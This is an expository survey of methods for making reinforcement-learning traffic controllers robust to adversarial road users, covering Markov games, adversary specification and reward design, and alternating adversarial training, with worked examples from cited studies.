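# Making reinforcement learning policies robust to adversarial agents in multi-agent traffic

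## How traffic controllers are learned, and why one hostile agent can break them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers use it to train software that drives cars, coordinates groups of connected vehicles and times traffic lights. Most training takes place in simulation, among road users that behave sensibly or at least predictably. Robustness research covers the case where one road user does not. The *defender* is the controller, or team of controllers, that researchers want to protect. The *adversary* is an agent in the same traffic that acts to make the defender fail.

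### One car at an intersection

A small problem from Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, shows the parts. A car has to go straight across an intersection that has no traffic lights, while four other cars pass through at constant speed. Every quarter of a second the car receives an *observation*, in this case the position and velocity of all five vehicles, which makes twenty numbers. It then chooses an *action*, one of nine accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s². The simulator moves everything forward and returns a *reward*:

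$$r = -6\left(\frac{v-5}{5}\right)^2 - 100\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i^2+0.01}$$

Here $v$ is the car's new speed in metres per second and $d_i$ is its new distance in metres from vehicle $i$. The first term penalises any departure from 5 m/s, and the second penalises closeness to other vehicles. The car loses 6 points a step for standing still, about as much as for being four metres from one other vehicle. At one metre, the closeness penalty is 99.

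The car should maximise the *return*, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted, rather than the next reward alone. Xie and Liu set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a penalty twenty seconds away counts about 45% as much as the same penalty now. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to what it does, and learning is the search for the policy with the highest return.

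Many algorithms conduct this search by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy from then on. Under a fixed policy the true values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. The network starts with poor estimates. After each step it compares its old estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for what came next, and moves the first towards the second. Over many crossings, the estimate for accelerating into a narrow gap falls wherever that choice led to near misses.

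The choice of reward function strongly affects collision rates even when no agent is hostile. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) compares agents trained with nine versions of a reward function. On three intersections not used in training, their collision rates ranged from 19.6% to 62.7%.

In Xie and Liu's set-up, the four other cars are in effect part of the environment's fixed dynamics. They hold their speed whatever the learner does, so the next state follows from the current state and the learner's own action.

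### Several vehicles that all choose

Once the other vehicles make choices too, the right model is a *Markov game*, in which several agents act in a shared, changing state and each has its own reward. For a defender $\nu$ and one other agent $\alpha$, the game consists of a set of states $S$, action sets $A_\nu$ and $A_\alpha$, a function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and pair of actions, and two reward functions $R_\nu$ and $R_\alpha$. If all agents share one reward, they form a team. If one agent gains exactly what the other loses, the game is zero-sum. Ordinary traffic is between the two, because drivers all want to avoid crashing but may each want to go first. Research has focused more on teams. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023) report in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* that most of the applications they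 reviewed involve cooperative scenarios.

Lifshits, Bilik and Katz (2026), in *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, extend the intersection example. Five cars approach, of which three learn and two drive at a constant 20 m/s. Once a second, each learning car raises or lowers its target speed. It gains 50 points for crossing, loses 300 for a collision and loses 5 for every other time step. A central "Master" network observes all the vehicles and broadcasts four numbers. Each learning car chooses its action using only those numbers and its own position and velocity. The Master receives the reward of the worst-off car still on its way, so it cannot score well by sacrificing one of them. When all the agents learn at once, each has to adapt to others whose behavior keeps changing. Lifshits and colleagues reduce this problem by training the Master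 and the cars in turn, freezing one while the other learns.

Like real cars, these cars operate under *partial observability*, meaning that each receives only an incomplete or inexact view of the state. A lorry hides a cyclist, a sensor misjudges a distance, and no sensor measures what another driver intends. Remembering past observations makes up for some of the missing information, since a driver who has braked twice for no reason is more suspect than one who has braked once. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. However, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Finding the best policies for a team with partial views takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas a fully observed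 problem with a single decision-maker takes only polynomial time.

The usual compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information in the simulator, including the true state and the other agents' policies. On the road, each agent acts on its own observations. Amato points out that nobody has formally defined the term, and some authors use it loosely. Lifshits and colleagues apply it to their system even though the Master still observes all the cars and broadcasts to them after training. The distinction matters for security because a policy that needs a broadcast while driving can fail if something goes wrong with the broadcast.

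Three training algorithms recur in this literature:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, improves a policy in small steps by removing the incentive to change an action's probability too far in one update.
- TD3, from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, learns continuous actions such as steering angles, and guards against over-optimism by trusting the lower of two value estimates and updating the policy less often.
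- MAPPO, which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested on StarCraft, simulated football and other games rather than traffic, is PPO for a team, with a value estimate that sees global information during training only.

### Three kinds of controller, and where they train

The simplest defender is a single car among others, as in Xie and Liu's problem. The second is a cooperating group of connected vehicles, which exchange messages to merge, change lanes, cross intersections or travel in a platoon (a closely spaced line of vehicles). The third is a traffic signal controller, which typically observes queues and waiting times, chooses which approach gets a green light, and earns reward for keeping delays short. An adversary that misleads a signal controller will more often cause a jam than a crash.

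All of them learn from simulated experience, and the simulator determines much of what they can learn. SUMO simulates whole road networks, including traffic signals, and moves each vehicle along its lane by a car-following rule. It has no camera images, and its standard rule keeps a safe gap, so background drivers do not normally cause crashes. Highway-env simulates small scenes, such as a merge or an intersection, from above. It leaves out perception and detailed vehicle dynamics, which Lifshits and colleagues see as an advantage because it isolates the coordination problem. CARLA renders three-dimensional streets with pedestrians and simulates cameras and laser scanners, but it needs much more computing power. MetaDrive assembles varied road layouts from building blocks with little computation, but it is less visually realistic than CARLA.

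These simulators are worst at representing other people. Background vehicles generally follow fixed rules or replay recordings, and a recorded car does not react when the defender does something new. Hua and colleagues list the lack of simulators that accurately model other road users among the obstacles to the approach. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider problem as the "reality gap", the loss of performance when a policy leaves the simulator for conditions that its training did not represent. Simulators normally don't include a driver who sets out to cause a crash, so researchers have to add one.

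### Why a good average is not robustness

Training maximises the *expected* return, which weights each situation by how often it occurs. Under the rewards used by Lifshits and colleagues, crashing instead of crossing successfully lowers a car's return by 350 points. Suppose a hostile driver appeared in one training episode in 10,000 and caused a crash every time. The car's average return would fall by 0.035 points, whereas one second of extra delay in every episode would reduce it by 5, so training would favour reducing delay over preventing these crashes.

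The learned estimates are also least reliable in situations that were rare in training. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that each update reduces error only on the small batch of experience it uses, with no guarantee about the error elsewhere. If a policy has trained only with cars moving at constant speed, its estimates for a car that stops in the middle of the junction are untested.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the gap. Lifshits and colleagues report no collisions in evaluation and an average crossing time of 7.8 steps, 38% better than the best rival method. They drew their 100 test episodes from the same 72 configurations used in training, and a random draw of that size would be expected to miss about a quarter of them. The two cars outside the system's control drove at a constant 20 m/s. In a further test, the system was trained with three learning cars and succeeded in 94% of trials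 with five, which is evidence that it copes with more partners. These results all measure *clean performance*, which is how well the defender drives when no adversary is present.

An adversary changes more than the frequency of bad situations, because its actions become the defender's inputs. In Xie and Liu's intersection, sixteen of the twenty numbers that the car observes describe other vehicles. In a simple platoon controller of the kind that Hua and colleagues set out, vehicle $i$ accelerates by

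$$k_p\big((x_{i-1}-x_i)-L_i\big)+k_d\,(v_{i-1}-v_i)$$

where $x$ is position, $v$ speed, $L_i$ the desired spacing, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ fix the strength of the response. Whoever drives vehicle $i-1$ therefore has a hand on the accelerator of vehicle $i$. The link can be less direct. The controller in *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tells vehicles to stop or go on the basis of the average waiting time in each direction, and rewards a "go" by that same waiting time. A car that loiters on one approach could raise the figure for everybody there, without touching a sensor or sending a false message.

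### The 2019 result on adversarial policies

How far an agent can exploit this channel became clear in games between simulated robots, not in traffic. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took policies that other researchers had trained by self-play (practice against earlier versions of the opponent) for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. They froze each defender and trained an adversary against it. Once the defender is frozen, its behaviour is a fixed part of the environment, and the two-player game turns into an ordinary problem for one learner:

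$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

The adversary's transition function $T_\alpha$ is the game's transition function with the defender's action drawn from its fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. The adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the defender's training. It could observe the defender's actions but not the internals of its network, and it received a reward only at the end of each game. A fixed defender is a fair assumption for vehicles too because, as Gleave and colleagues argue, developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then leave it unchanged.

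In the game "You Shall Not Pass", a humanoid runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while an adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, which the rules allowed, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a constant. The blinded runner beat the same adversary in 99% of games, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, which makes it unlikely that the runner simply lost to a better player.

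Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game and in simulated sumo, although they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. Limited experience therefore explains only part of the weakness, because these defenders coped with most odd behaviour but failed when an optimiser had selected it. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, adds that the adversaries do not look like challenging opponents to humans, which makes such failures hard to find by hand.

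The attack did not work everywhere. In sumo between humanoids, where a fallen player loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One defender fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, where it could manipulate 15 numbers through its joint positions, compared with 24 for the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that defenders are easier to fool when the adversary controls more of what they observe. However, the comparison covers only two body types, which also differ in other ways.

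They also tried to fix the runner by training it further against a mixture of the adversary and the ordinary blocker. The adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%, but the ordinary blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. Running the attack again then produced a new adversary that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner. Retraining looked more promising in later work on competitive games. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports stronger adversaries than earlier methods produced, and finds that retraining a defender against them also made it substantially more resilient to adversaries from other algorithms.

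Two differences limit how far these results apply to roads. First, Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving. Other drivers can force a car that always brakes to avoid a collision to give way, but nobody would want to train that braking out entirely. Second, a hostile car may control less of what the victim observes. A single hostile car in Xie and Liu's intersection controls four of the twenty observed numbers, far fewer than a humanoid wrestler does, though it could affect more of the input to a policy that drives from camera images. But a hostile car can also do damage without confusing other cars, by getting in their way.

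## Specifying the adversary: what it controls, wants and knows

A car that confuses its victim and a car that blocks the road are different adversaries, and training against one may not help against the other. Designers therefore have to specify, before training starts, what the adversary controls, what limits it, what it knows about the defender and what it is rewarded for. Adversaries that share these features belong to the same *adversary type*. Designers also have to specify what the defender knows, because some defences work only when the defender can tell which road user is hostile.

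### What the adversary controls

The simplest adversary drives its own vehicle and affects the defender only as ordinary traffic does, through its position, its speed and the room it leaves.

Another possibility is a compromised member of the defender's own team, such as one car in a platoon whose software an attacker has taken over. This adversary receives the team's messages, and the other members rely on it to do its share. The harm from its attack is hard to isolate because the team also suffers from losing a working partner. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a cooperative team's failure rate could rise severely when a single member acted at random. A fair test should therefore compare the compromised team with both a healthy team and a team in which one member acts at random.

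An adversary can also control the data that others receive. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq, 2020) studies attackers who pose as nonexistent vehicles in messages to a traffic signal controller. These attackers need not be on the road, and their fake vehicles cannot crash and do not have to obey the laws of motion.

Some studies use an adversary that is not a road user. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) trains a car on an empty road while an adversary adds small errors to the car's steering and acceleration. The errors represent inaccuracies in how the simulator models a real vehicle and its surroundings. Such results are weak evidence about hostile drivers, but they do show how much the adversary's reward matters.

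### What limits it, and what it knows

An adversary without limits would nearly always win, so what a defeat shows about a policy depends on the limits set. Ma and colleagues cap each error at 20% of the car's own maximum, or 0.6 m/s² for acceleration and 4° for steering. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for finding failures on a two-lane highway, gives its adversarial car a small set of driving manoeuvres, which the simulator translates into fixed low-level controls. This speeds up learning, but the test misses attacks that need finer control. Designers can also make the adversary obey traffic rules, or cap the number of hostile agents or of hostile manoeuvres per trip. Al Mallah and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to go unnoticed keeps the number of fake vehicles within each lane's capacity, since a larger number might set off an alarm.

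The adversary's knowledge includes both what it sees during the attack and what it could learn beforehand. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) gives the training algorithm access to the observations and policies of every agent, including the car under test. That suits developers looking for faults in their own software, but few outside attackers would know so much. *VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker cannot see the victim's reward. The attacker instead guesses a reward function, which credits the victim for reaching its goal and penalises acceleration and collisions, and uses it to learn which situations are bad for the victim. Peng and colleagues give their adversaries even less information, with no access to the victims' networks, observations, actions or rewards. These adversaries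 find out how the victims fared only when an episode ends.

Such restrictions weaken the adversary less if it can practise without limit. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, hide the signals' policy from a group of attacking vehicles but let the vehicles practise against it for about 3,000 simulated runs. They estimate that 1,000 runs could take at least a year in real life, and recommend updating the signals' policy often so that attackers cannot keep up. A specification should therefore state how much practice the adversary gets, as well as what it can see.

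### Three ways of being hidden

A *hidden adversary* is one whose presence, identity or objective the defender does not observe. If its presence is hidden, the defender cannot tell whether any driver is hostile and must balance safety against needless caution. If its identity is hidden, the defender knows that some driver is hostile but not which one. If its objective is hidden, the defender may know which car to watch and still respond wrongly, because giving way can defeat a driver who wants a crash but helps one who wants to hold up traffic.

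The number of situations the defender may face grows much faster if more than one vehicle can be hostile. Suppose there are $n$ other vehicles and $m$ objectives an adversary could have. With at most one adversary, there are $1+nm$ possible situations. If any number of vehicles may be hostile, each with its own objective, there are $(1+m)^n$. For ten vehicles and two objectives, that is 21 situations in the first case and 59,049 in the second.

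A defence can work without some information about the adversary, but not all of it. In the model of Al Mallah and colleagues, the signal controller has no information about which intersections the attacker has chosen, and it follows the same strategy whether or not an attack is under way. The attacker's presence and identity can therefore stay hidden, but its objective must be known in advance, because the model assumes that the attacker aims to reduce traffic flow.

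Peng and colleagues provide some evidence on how the number of adversaries affects a defence, though from a StarCraft battle rather than from traffic. They tested PATROL, a defence that relies on prior knowledge of the attacker. The defended side won 82% of battles under attack, but only 38% after the adversaries had retrained and their number had changed. The retraining may explain some of that drop.

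### Rewards that oppose the defender

The usual starting point is a zero-sum reward, $r_\alpha=-r_\nu$. This takes no extra design work, but any oddity in the defender's reward carries over to the adversary's. Xie and Liu's reward, for example, penalizes a car at an intersection far more for being very close to another vehicle than for standing still. An adversary with the opposite reward would earn more by creeping alongside the car than by blocking its path from a distance, even if no crash followed.

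In 2019, Ma and colleagues compared the zero-sum reward with what they call a *semi-competitive* one. Their car starts at 10 m/s in the middle of a straight three-lane road and has to keep to a randomly assigned lane or change into it, in runs of up to ten seconds. It earns reward for speed and for staying close to the centre of the target lane. Leaving the road costs 5 points and ends the run. Under zero-sum training they observed three kinds of failure:

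- The car became too cautious to drive well.
- The car failed so much early in training that it never recovered.
- The adversary applied the largest permitted error almost constantly, so the car adapted to that one habit and coped badly with other errors.

The semi-competitive adversary receives

$$r_\alpha=-r_\nu+r_c$$

where $r_c$ pays 3 points per step for keeping the steering error below its maximum and 3 more for doing the same with acceleration. Early in training, when the car handles even weak errors badly, the adversary can be gentle and collect the bonus. As the car improves, the adversary needs stronger errors to do harm.

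Ma and colleagues intend their adversary to cause failures with the smallest possible error, but their figures suggest that it does better by disturbing the car without crashing it. The car can earn at most 3.5 points a step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gains at least 2.5 points a step even when the car drives perfectly. Forcing the car off the road brings at most 11 points and ends the run, and the adversary could collect more than that in another five steps, or a quarter of a second. Avoiding a crash would leave the car in situations from which it can recover.

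Each trained policy ran 500 times in each test. One robust policy combined the semi-competitive reward with *fictitious self-play*, in which each side trains against the average of the other's past behaviour. It had no collisions against a newly trained adversary, while a policy trained without errors quickly got worse as the adversary improved. It was also safer when the simulated car had slower steering or different axle positions, though it earned slightly less driving reward. However, most of the robust policies did worse than the ordinary one on both safety and efficiency. The semi-competitive reward clearly helped only when combined with fictitious self-play, and only against errors in the car's own controls.

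### Rewards for crashes and for plausible driving

A collision reward, which the adversary receives when the defender crashes, is simpler. It requires no knowledge of the defender's reward, but it encourages the adversary to ram the defender. If a car swerves into the defender from two metres away, no policy could have avoided the crash, so the crash is useless for evaluating or training the defender.

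Wachi tackled this problem in 2019 by giving each adversary an ordinary driver's interests as well:

$$r_i=\hat r_i+\alpha\,\bar r_i$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is a personal reward for staying on the road and arriving quickly, $\bar r_i$ is the reward for making the tested car fail, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. An adversary that rams the tested car loses much of its personal reward.

The tested car followed fixed rules in AirSim, a three-dimensional simulator. It tracked a path that a human had demonstrated along a two-lane, one-way coastal road, and kept its distance from the nearest vehicle when that vehicle came too close. It failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. With one adversary, Wachi measured these failure rates over 1,000 episodes:

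| Adversary's training | Tested car failed | Adversary failed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both rewards | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with credit spread over time | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| The same, with a check on who caused the failure | 65.6% | 2.0% |
| Full method | 78.1% | 2.8% |

The pure attacker succeeded almost every time, but ruined its own trip just as often. Simply adding the personal reward produced an adversary barely more dangerous than an ordinary driver. The tested car rarely failed, so the adversary rarely received the signal it was supposed to learn from. A developer who stopped there might have concluded that the tested car was safe, when the adversary had not learned to attack it.

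The improvement came from three additions. Wachi spread the reward for a failure over the whole episode, giving more credit to moments when the adversary was close to the tested car. He re-ran failures with fewer adversaries to find out which adversaries had been necessary. He also stored failures separately from successes, so that training could draw on the rare failures more often. With two adversaries, the full method made the tested car fail in 84.5% of episodes. In one example, the tested car hit a rock without the adversary touching anything.

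Wachi's result does not show that the adversary drove realistically. Its failure rate matched that of an ordinary driver, but a car can avoid crashing and still drive in ways that no human would. The measurements also do not establish whether the tested car could have avoided failure. Later generators of *solvable scenarios* address this problem. The tested car followed very simple rules, so its 78% failure rate does not apply to a full driving system.

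Later work also rewarded the adversary for causing failures and penalized it for bad driving. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the adversary has to follow its lane and make the other car fail without crashing itself. *Dynasto* rewards only failures that count as valid, and takes the adversary's sideways speed and a reaction time into account. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) makes the balance adjustable. The adversary loses 1 point for a collision at low intensity but gains 1 point at higher intensity. It is always penalized for leaving the road, and it loses half a point per step for driving below 1 m/s, so it cannot gain much by parking in the way. Changing the intensity lets one simulator produce both pushy drivers and attackers who accept a crash,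 but a reported failure rate means little without the intensity setting.

### An adversary that repeats itself

Even a well-behaved adversary is misleading if it uses only one attack. Once it has found a reliable way to cause crashes, trying anything else lowers its reward, so it keeps exploiting the same weakness. The defender learns to handle that attack and looks more robust than it is. Cai and colleagues try to prevent this by rewarding the adversary for reaching unfamiliar situations.

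Their method adds two neural networks. One, $g$, has random weights that never change. The other, $\hat g$, trains to predict the output of $g$ in the situations that the attacker visits. Its predictions become accurate for familiar situations and stay poor for new ones, so the error is a measure of novelty, and the attacker receives it as a bonus:

$$r^{\text{novel}}=\lVert \hat g(\varphi(s))-g(\varphi(s))\rVert^2$$

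The input $\varphi(s)$ consists of features from the network that estimates how well the victim will do in situation $s$. Novelty therefore depends on features relevant to the victim's performance, rather than on every visible detail.

The tests used highway-env with one attacker and one victim. At a junction without signals, an attacker trained with PPO alone caused crashes in 21.6% of runs. Adding the estimate of the victim's prospects raised the rate only to 22.2%, but adding the novelty bonus as well raised it to 83.4%. At junctions with signals, the full method raised the rate from 7.3% to 23.8% when the victim was turning right, and from 2.2% to 46.0% when it was turning left.

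These figures show that the attacker is stronger, but not that it is more varied. The evidence for variety is that the victim responded with a wider range of actions and that, across four types of crash, there were more crashes on average than with other methods, though not of every type. Cai and colleagues then trained victims against the attacker. At the junction without signals, a victim trained this way avoided a crash in 97.0% of runs against an attacker trained with TD3. It avoided a crash in 98.0% of runs against randomly placed cars, but this was no improvement, because those cars had caused crashes in only 1.2% of runs before the training. The comparison also omits the hardest test, which is to train a new attacker with the same method against the newly trained victim.

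### Bystanders and colluders

Some adversaries affect their victims only through the shared environment. Peng and colleagues train neutral agents of this kind, which take no part in the victims' task. The victims' reward is private, so the neutral agents learn from observable signs that the victims are failing, such as damage and delay. In four StarCraft battles, the neutral agents cut the victims' win rate from at least 95% to 10% or less.

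In a highway-env test on a highway with three victims, three hostile cars and two other vehicles, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with one victim, three hostile cars and two others, it fell from 72% to 28%. These are large effects, but half of the vehicles at the intersection were hostile, and the victim already failed in more than a quarter of runs without an attack. The word "bystander" also fits roads less well than StarCraft, because any car on the same road can get in another's way. A defence designed for corrupted observations raised success under attack at the intersection from 28% to 44%. However, success without an attack also rose, from 72% to 82%, so part of the gain may reflect better driving.

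Colluding vehicles may instead want to shorten their own trips. In a study by Qu and colleagues, 30 of 493 vehicles in a simulation of Monaco's road network did this by sending false information to learned traffic signals. Their average waiting time fell from 15.3 to 1.2 seconds. The other vehicles' average wait rose from 25.3 to 40.9 seconds, and their trips took 13.3% longer. By these averages, the colluders saved about seven minutes of waiting in total, while the other vehicles lost about two hours. The harm to others varied widely across five random choices of colluders. The benefit to each colluder shrank as the group grew from five vehicles to 30, because they increasingly competed for the same green lights.

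The colluders use much the same channel as the attackers in Al Mallah and colleagues' model, but for a different purpose. The attacker in that model is a saboteur, whose payoff on a lane is the most traffic the lane could carry minus the traffic it does carry. The colluders gain nothing from a jam and cause one only as a side effect. Someone designing a defence against saboteurs would expect false data where it does the most damage, but colluders send it wherever they happen to be driving.

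### A specification for a four-vehicle intersection

The following specification covers one adversary type at an intersection without traffic lights. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Scene | Four cars approach, one from each side. Cars 1 and 2 are the defender and exchange messages. Cars 3 and 4 belong to other people. |
| What the adversary controls | Either car 3 or car 4. It cannot read or change messages. |
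| Physical limits | Acceleration between −4 and +4 m/s², speed up to 14 m/s. |
| Traffic rules | The adversary stays in its lane. |
| Number of agents and attacks | At most one adversary, with up to two hostile manoeuvres of three seconds each. An ordinary driver model controls the car the rest of the time. |
| What the adversary sees | The positions and speeds of all four cars. |
| What it can learn beforehand | 100,000 simulated crossings against a frozen copy of the defender, without access to its networks or reward. |
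| What the defender sees | The positions and speeds of all four cars, with nothing to mark the adversary. |
| Hidden presence | Half of all crossings have no adversary. |
| Hidden identity | In the other half, the adversary is car 3 or car 4 with equal probability. |
| Hidden objective | It seeks either a collision involving car 1 or 2, or a delay that keeps one of them from crossing within 20 seconds, with equal probability. |
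| Adversary's reward | $F-C$ at the end of the crossing. $F$ is 1 if the adversary achieves its objective and a replay finds actions by which the defender would have avoided the failure. $C$ is 1 if the adversary itself crashes. Both are otherwise 0. |

The defender faces five possible situations: no adversary, or an adversary that controls one of two cars and has one of two objectives. The adversary normally scores zero for ordinary driving. If it rams the defender, it scores zero at best, and loses a point if the defender had no escape. It scores the full point for a feint that leads car 1 to swerve into car 2, if a better response was available.

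This reward can also miss mistakes by car 1. If the adversary brakes suddenly and car 1 hits it from behind, the two terms cancel out, even though car 1 may have been following too closely. A second type of adversary, with no penalty for being hit from behind, would cover that case.

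## Alternating training against one learned adversary

The most direct way to prepare a defender for a specified adversary is *adversarial training*, which means training the defender against an adversary built or trained to defeat it. A fixed adversary soon goes out of date, because a defender that has learned to handle it will have different weaknesses. Many methods therefore alternate between training the adversary and training the defender.

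### The objective and the procedure

The goal is a defender that does as well as possible against the opponent that is worst for it:

$$\max_{\pi_\nu}\ \min_{\pi_\alpha}\ J(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$$

Here $J$ is the defender's expected return when the defender follows policy $\pi_\nu$ and the adversary follows $\pi_\alpha$. The inner minimum gives the defender's return against the most damaging adversary that the specification allows. The outer maximum gives the defender with the highest return against its own worst adversary. The adversary effectively moves second, like an attacker who buys a finished car and practises against it.

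Nobody can compute the inner minimum for every possible defender, since each one would need an adversary of its own. Alternating training deals with one defender at a time:

1. Train the defender in ordinary traffic until it drives well.
2. Freeze the defender and train an adversary against it.
3. Freeze the adversary and resume training the defender in traffic that includes the adversary.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new defender.

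Steps 2 and 3 make up one round. Each step searches for a *best response*, the policy that does best against the other side's fixed policy. Because the other side is fixed, each step is an ordinary problem for a single learner, as in the attacks by Gleave and colleagues.

The procedure matches the max-min objective only if the adversary's reward is the negative of the defender's. If the adversary is instead rewarded for crashes or penalised for implausible driving, the defender learns to handle the attacks favoured by that reward, but other behaviour might lower the defender's reward more.

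### Rounds, ordinary traffic and when to stop

Developers have to decide how often the adversary appears while the defender retrains. Suppose a fast policy earns 10 points per trip in ordinary traffic and 2 points against the adversary, while a cautious policy earns 7 points in both cases. If the adversary appears in a share $p$ of training episodes, the fast policy averages $10-8p$ points, so the cautious policy scores higher when $p$ exceeds 37.5%. Unless the defender can recognise the adversary and switch between the two styles, it has to settle on one, and $p$ largely determines which.

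Each round needs two training runs, which limits the number of rounds. After step 3, the defender is only known to handle an adversary trained to beat its predecessor. The last step should therefore be another attack, with at least as much training as the earlier ones, because an undertrained adversary makes any defender look robust. A sensible rule is to stop when several newly trained adversaries all fail to push the failure rate above a limit fixed in advance, and clean performance is still acceptable. Searching for the worst case is a separate problem that belongs to testing.

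### One round at a T-intersection

Most published traffic experiments stop after one round. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies*, call their version MAD-ARL. They placed two defending cars and one adversary near a T-intersection in CARLA. The defenders had to drive straight across while the adversary turned left. All three cars learned with PPO, used 84-by-84-pixel camera images to choose among nine driving commands, and did not communicate.

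Sharif and Marijan first trained the two defenders together for 610 episodes without an adversary. They then trained the adversary for 101 episodes against one defender, after which it faced both. The defenders then retrained for 306 episodes with the frozen adversary always present. Sharif and Marijan ran this whole procedure twice, each time with a differently rewarded adversary. Both adversaries earned reward for progress and speed. One also earned a large bonus for collisions and a small one for leaving the road or its lane, while the other received only the small bonus.

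Each test consisted of 50 episodes. The figures below give the average share of an episode in which each defender was in error. The first car's figure is before the slash and the second car's is after it.

| Test condition | Collision with a car | Off the road or out of lane |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary, before retraining | 0% / 0% | 9.3% / 28.3% |
| Collision-rewarded adversary, before retraining | 19.5% / 9.6% | 16.5% / 37.7% |
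| Collision-rewarded adversary, after retraining | 25.6% / 39.3% | 4.3% / 21.1% |
| Off-road-rewarded adversary, before retraining | 54.8% / 40.5% | 90.7% / 97.5% |
| Off-road-rewarded adversary, after retraining | 8.3% / 7.0% | 3.6% / 16.9% |

The adversary that was not rewarded for collisions caused far more of them than the one that was, and it was also better to train against. Retraining against the collision-seeking adversary made collisions between cars more frequent, which Sharif and Marijan attribute to deliberate crashes that the defenders mostly could not recover from.

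The improvement against the other adversary is smaller than it looks. The first collision still came after about 15 seconds for one car and 14 seconds for the other, almost the same as before retraining. Sharif and Marijan explain that the cars recovered after the first collision and then drove safely, but on a real road the first collision is the one that matters. Part of the improvement may also come from extra training. Even with an adversary present, the retrained cars left their lanes less often than the original cars had without one, which suggests that the original training was too short. A comparison with cars trained for another 306 episodes without an adversary would separate the two effects. The retrained cars were tested only with an adversary present, so their performance without one is unknown.

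### One round on a highway

*Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) reports an apparently perfect result for a defender that drives behind one other car on a two-lane highway in highway-env. Once a second, the defender can change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and its speed stays between 20 and 30 m/s. An episode ends when there is a collision, when the defender overtakes, or after 30 seconds.

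The defender first trained behind a rule-based driver for 2,000 episodes. The adversary then took over the car in front. It started from a copy of the defender's network, so it could already drive, and it was rewarded for driving well, getting closer to the defender and colliding with it. The defender then retrained for another 2,000 episodes with the adversary always in front. Doreste and colleagues repeated each stage ten times and tested every policy in ten batches of 2,000 episodes.

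The original defenders crashed in 1% of episodes on average when driving behind the rule-based driver. The defender chosen for the attack hardly ever crashed behind that driver, but it crashed in 95% of episodes against the adversaries. After retraining, all ten new defenders had a failure rate of zero.

The defenders achieved this by slowing to 20 m/s, the lowest speed the simulator lets either car choose, and staying there. They therefore never catch up with the car in front. Every recorded episode ran for the full 30 seconds, which means the defenders never overtook. An adversary that could brake to a standstill might defeat this defence at once.

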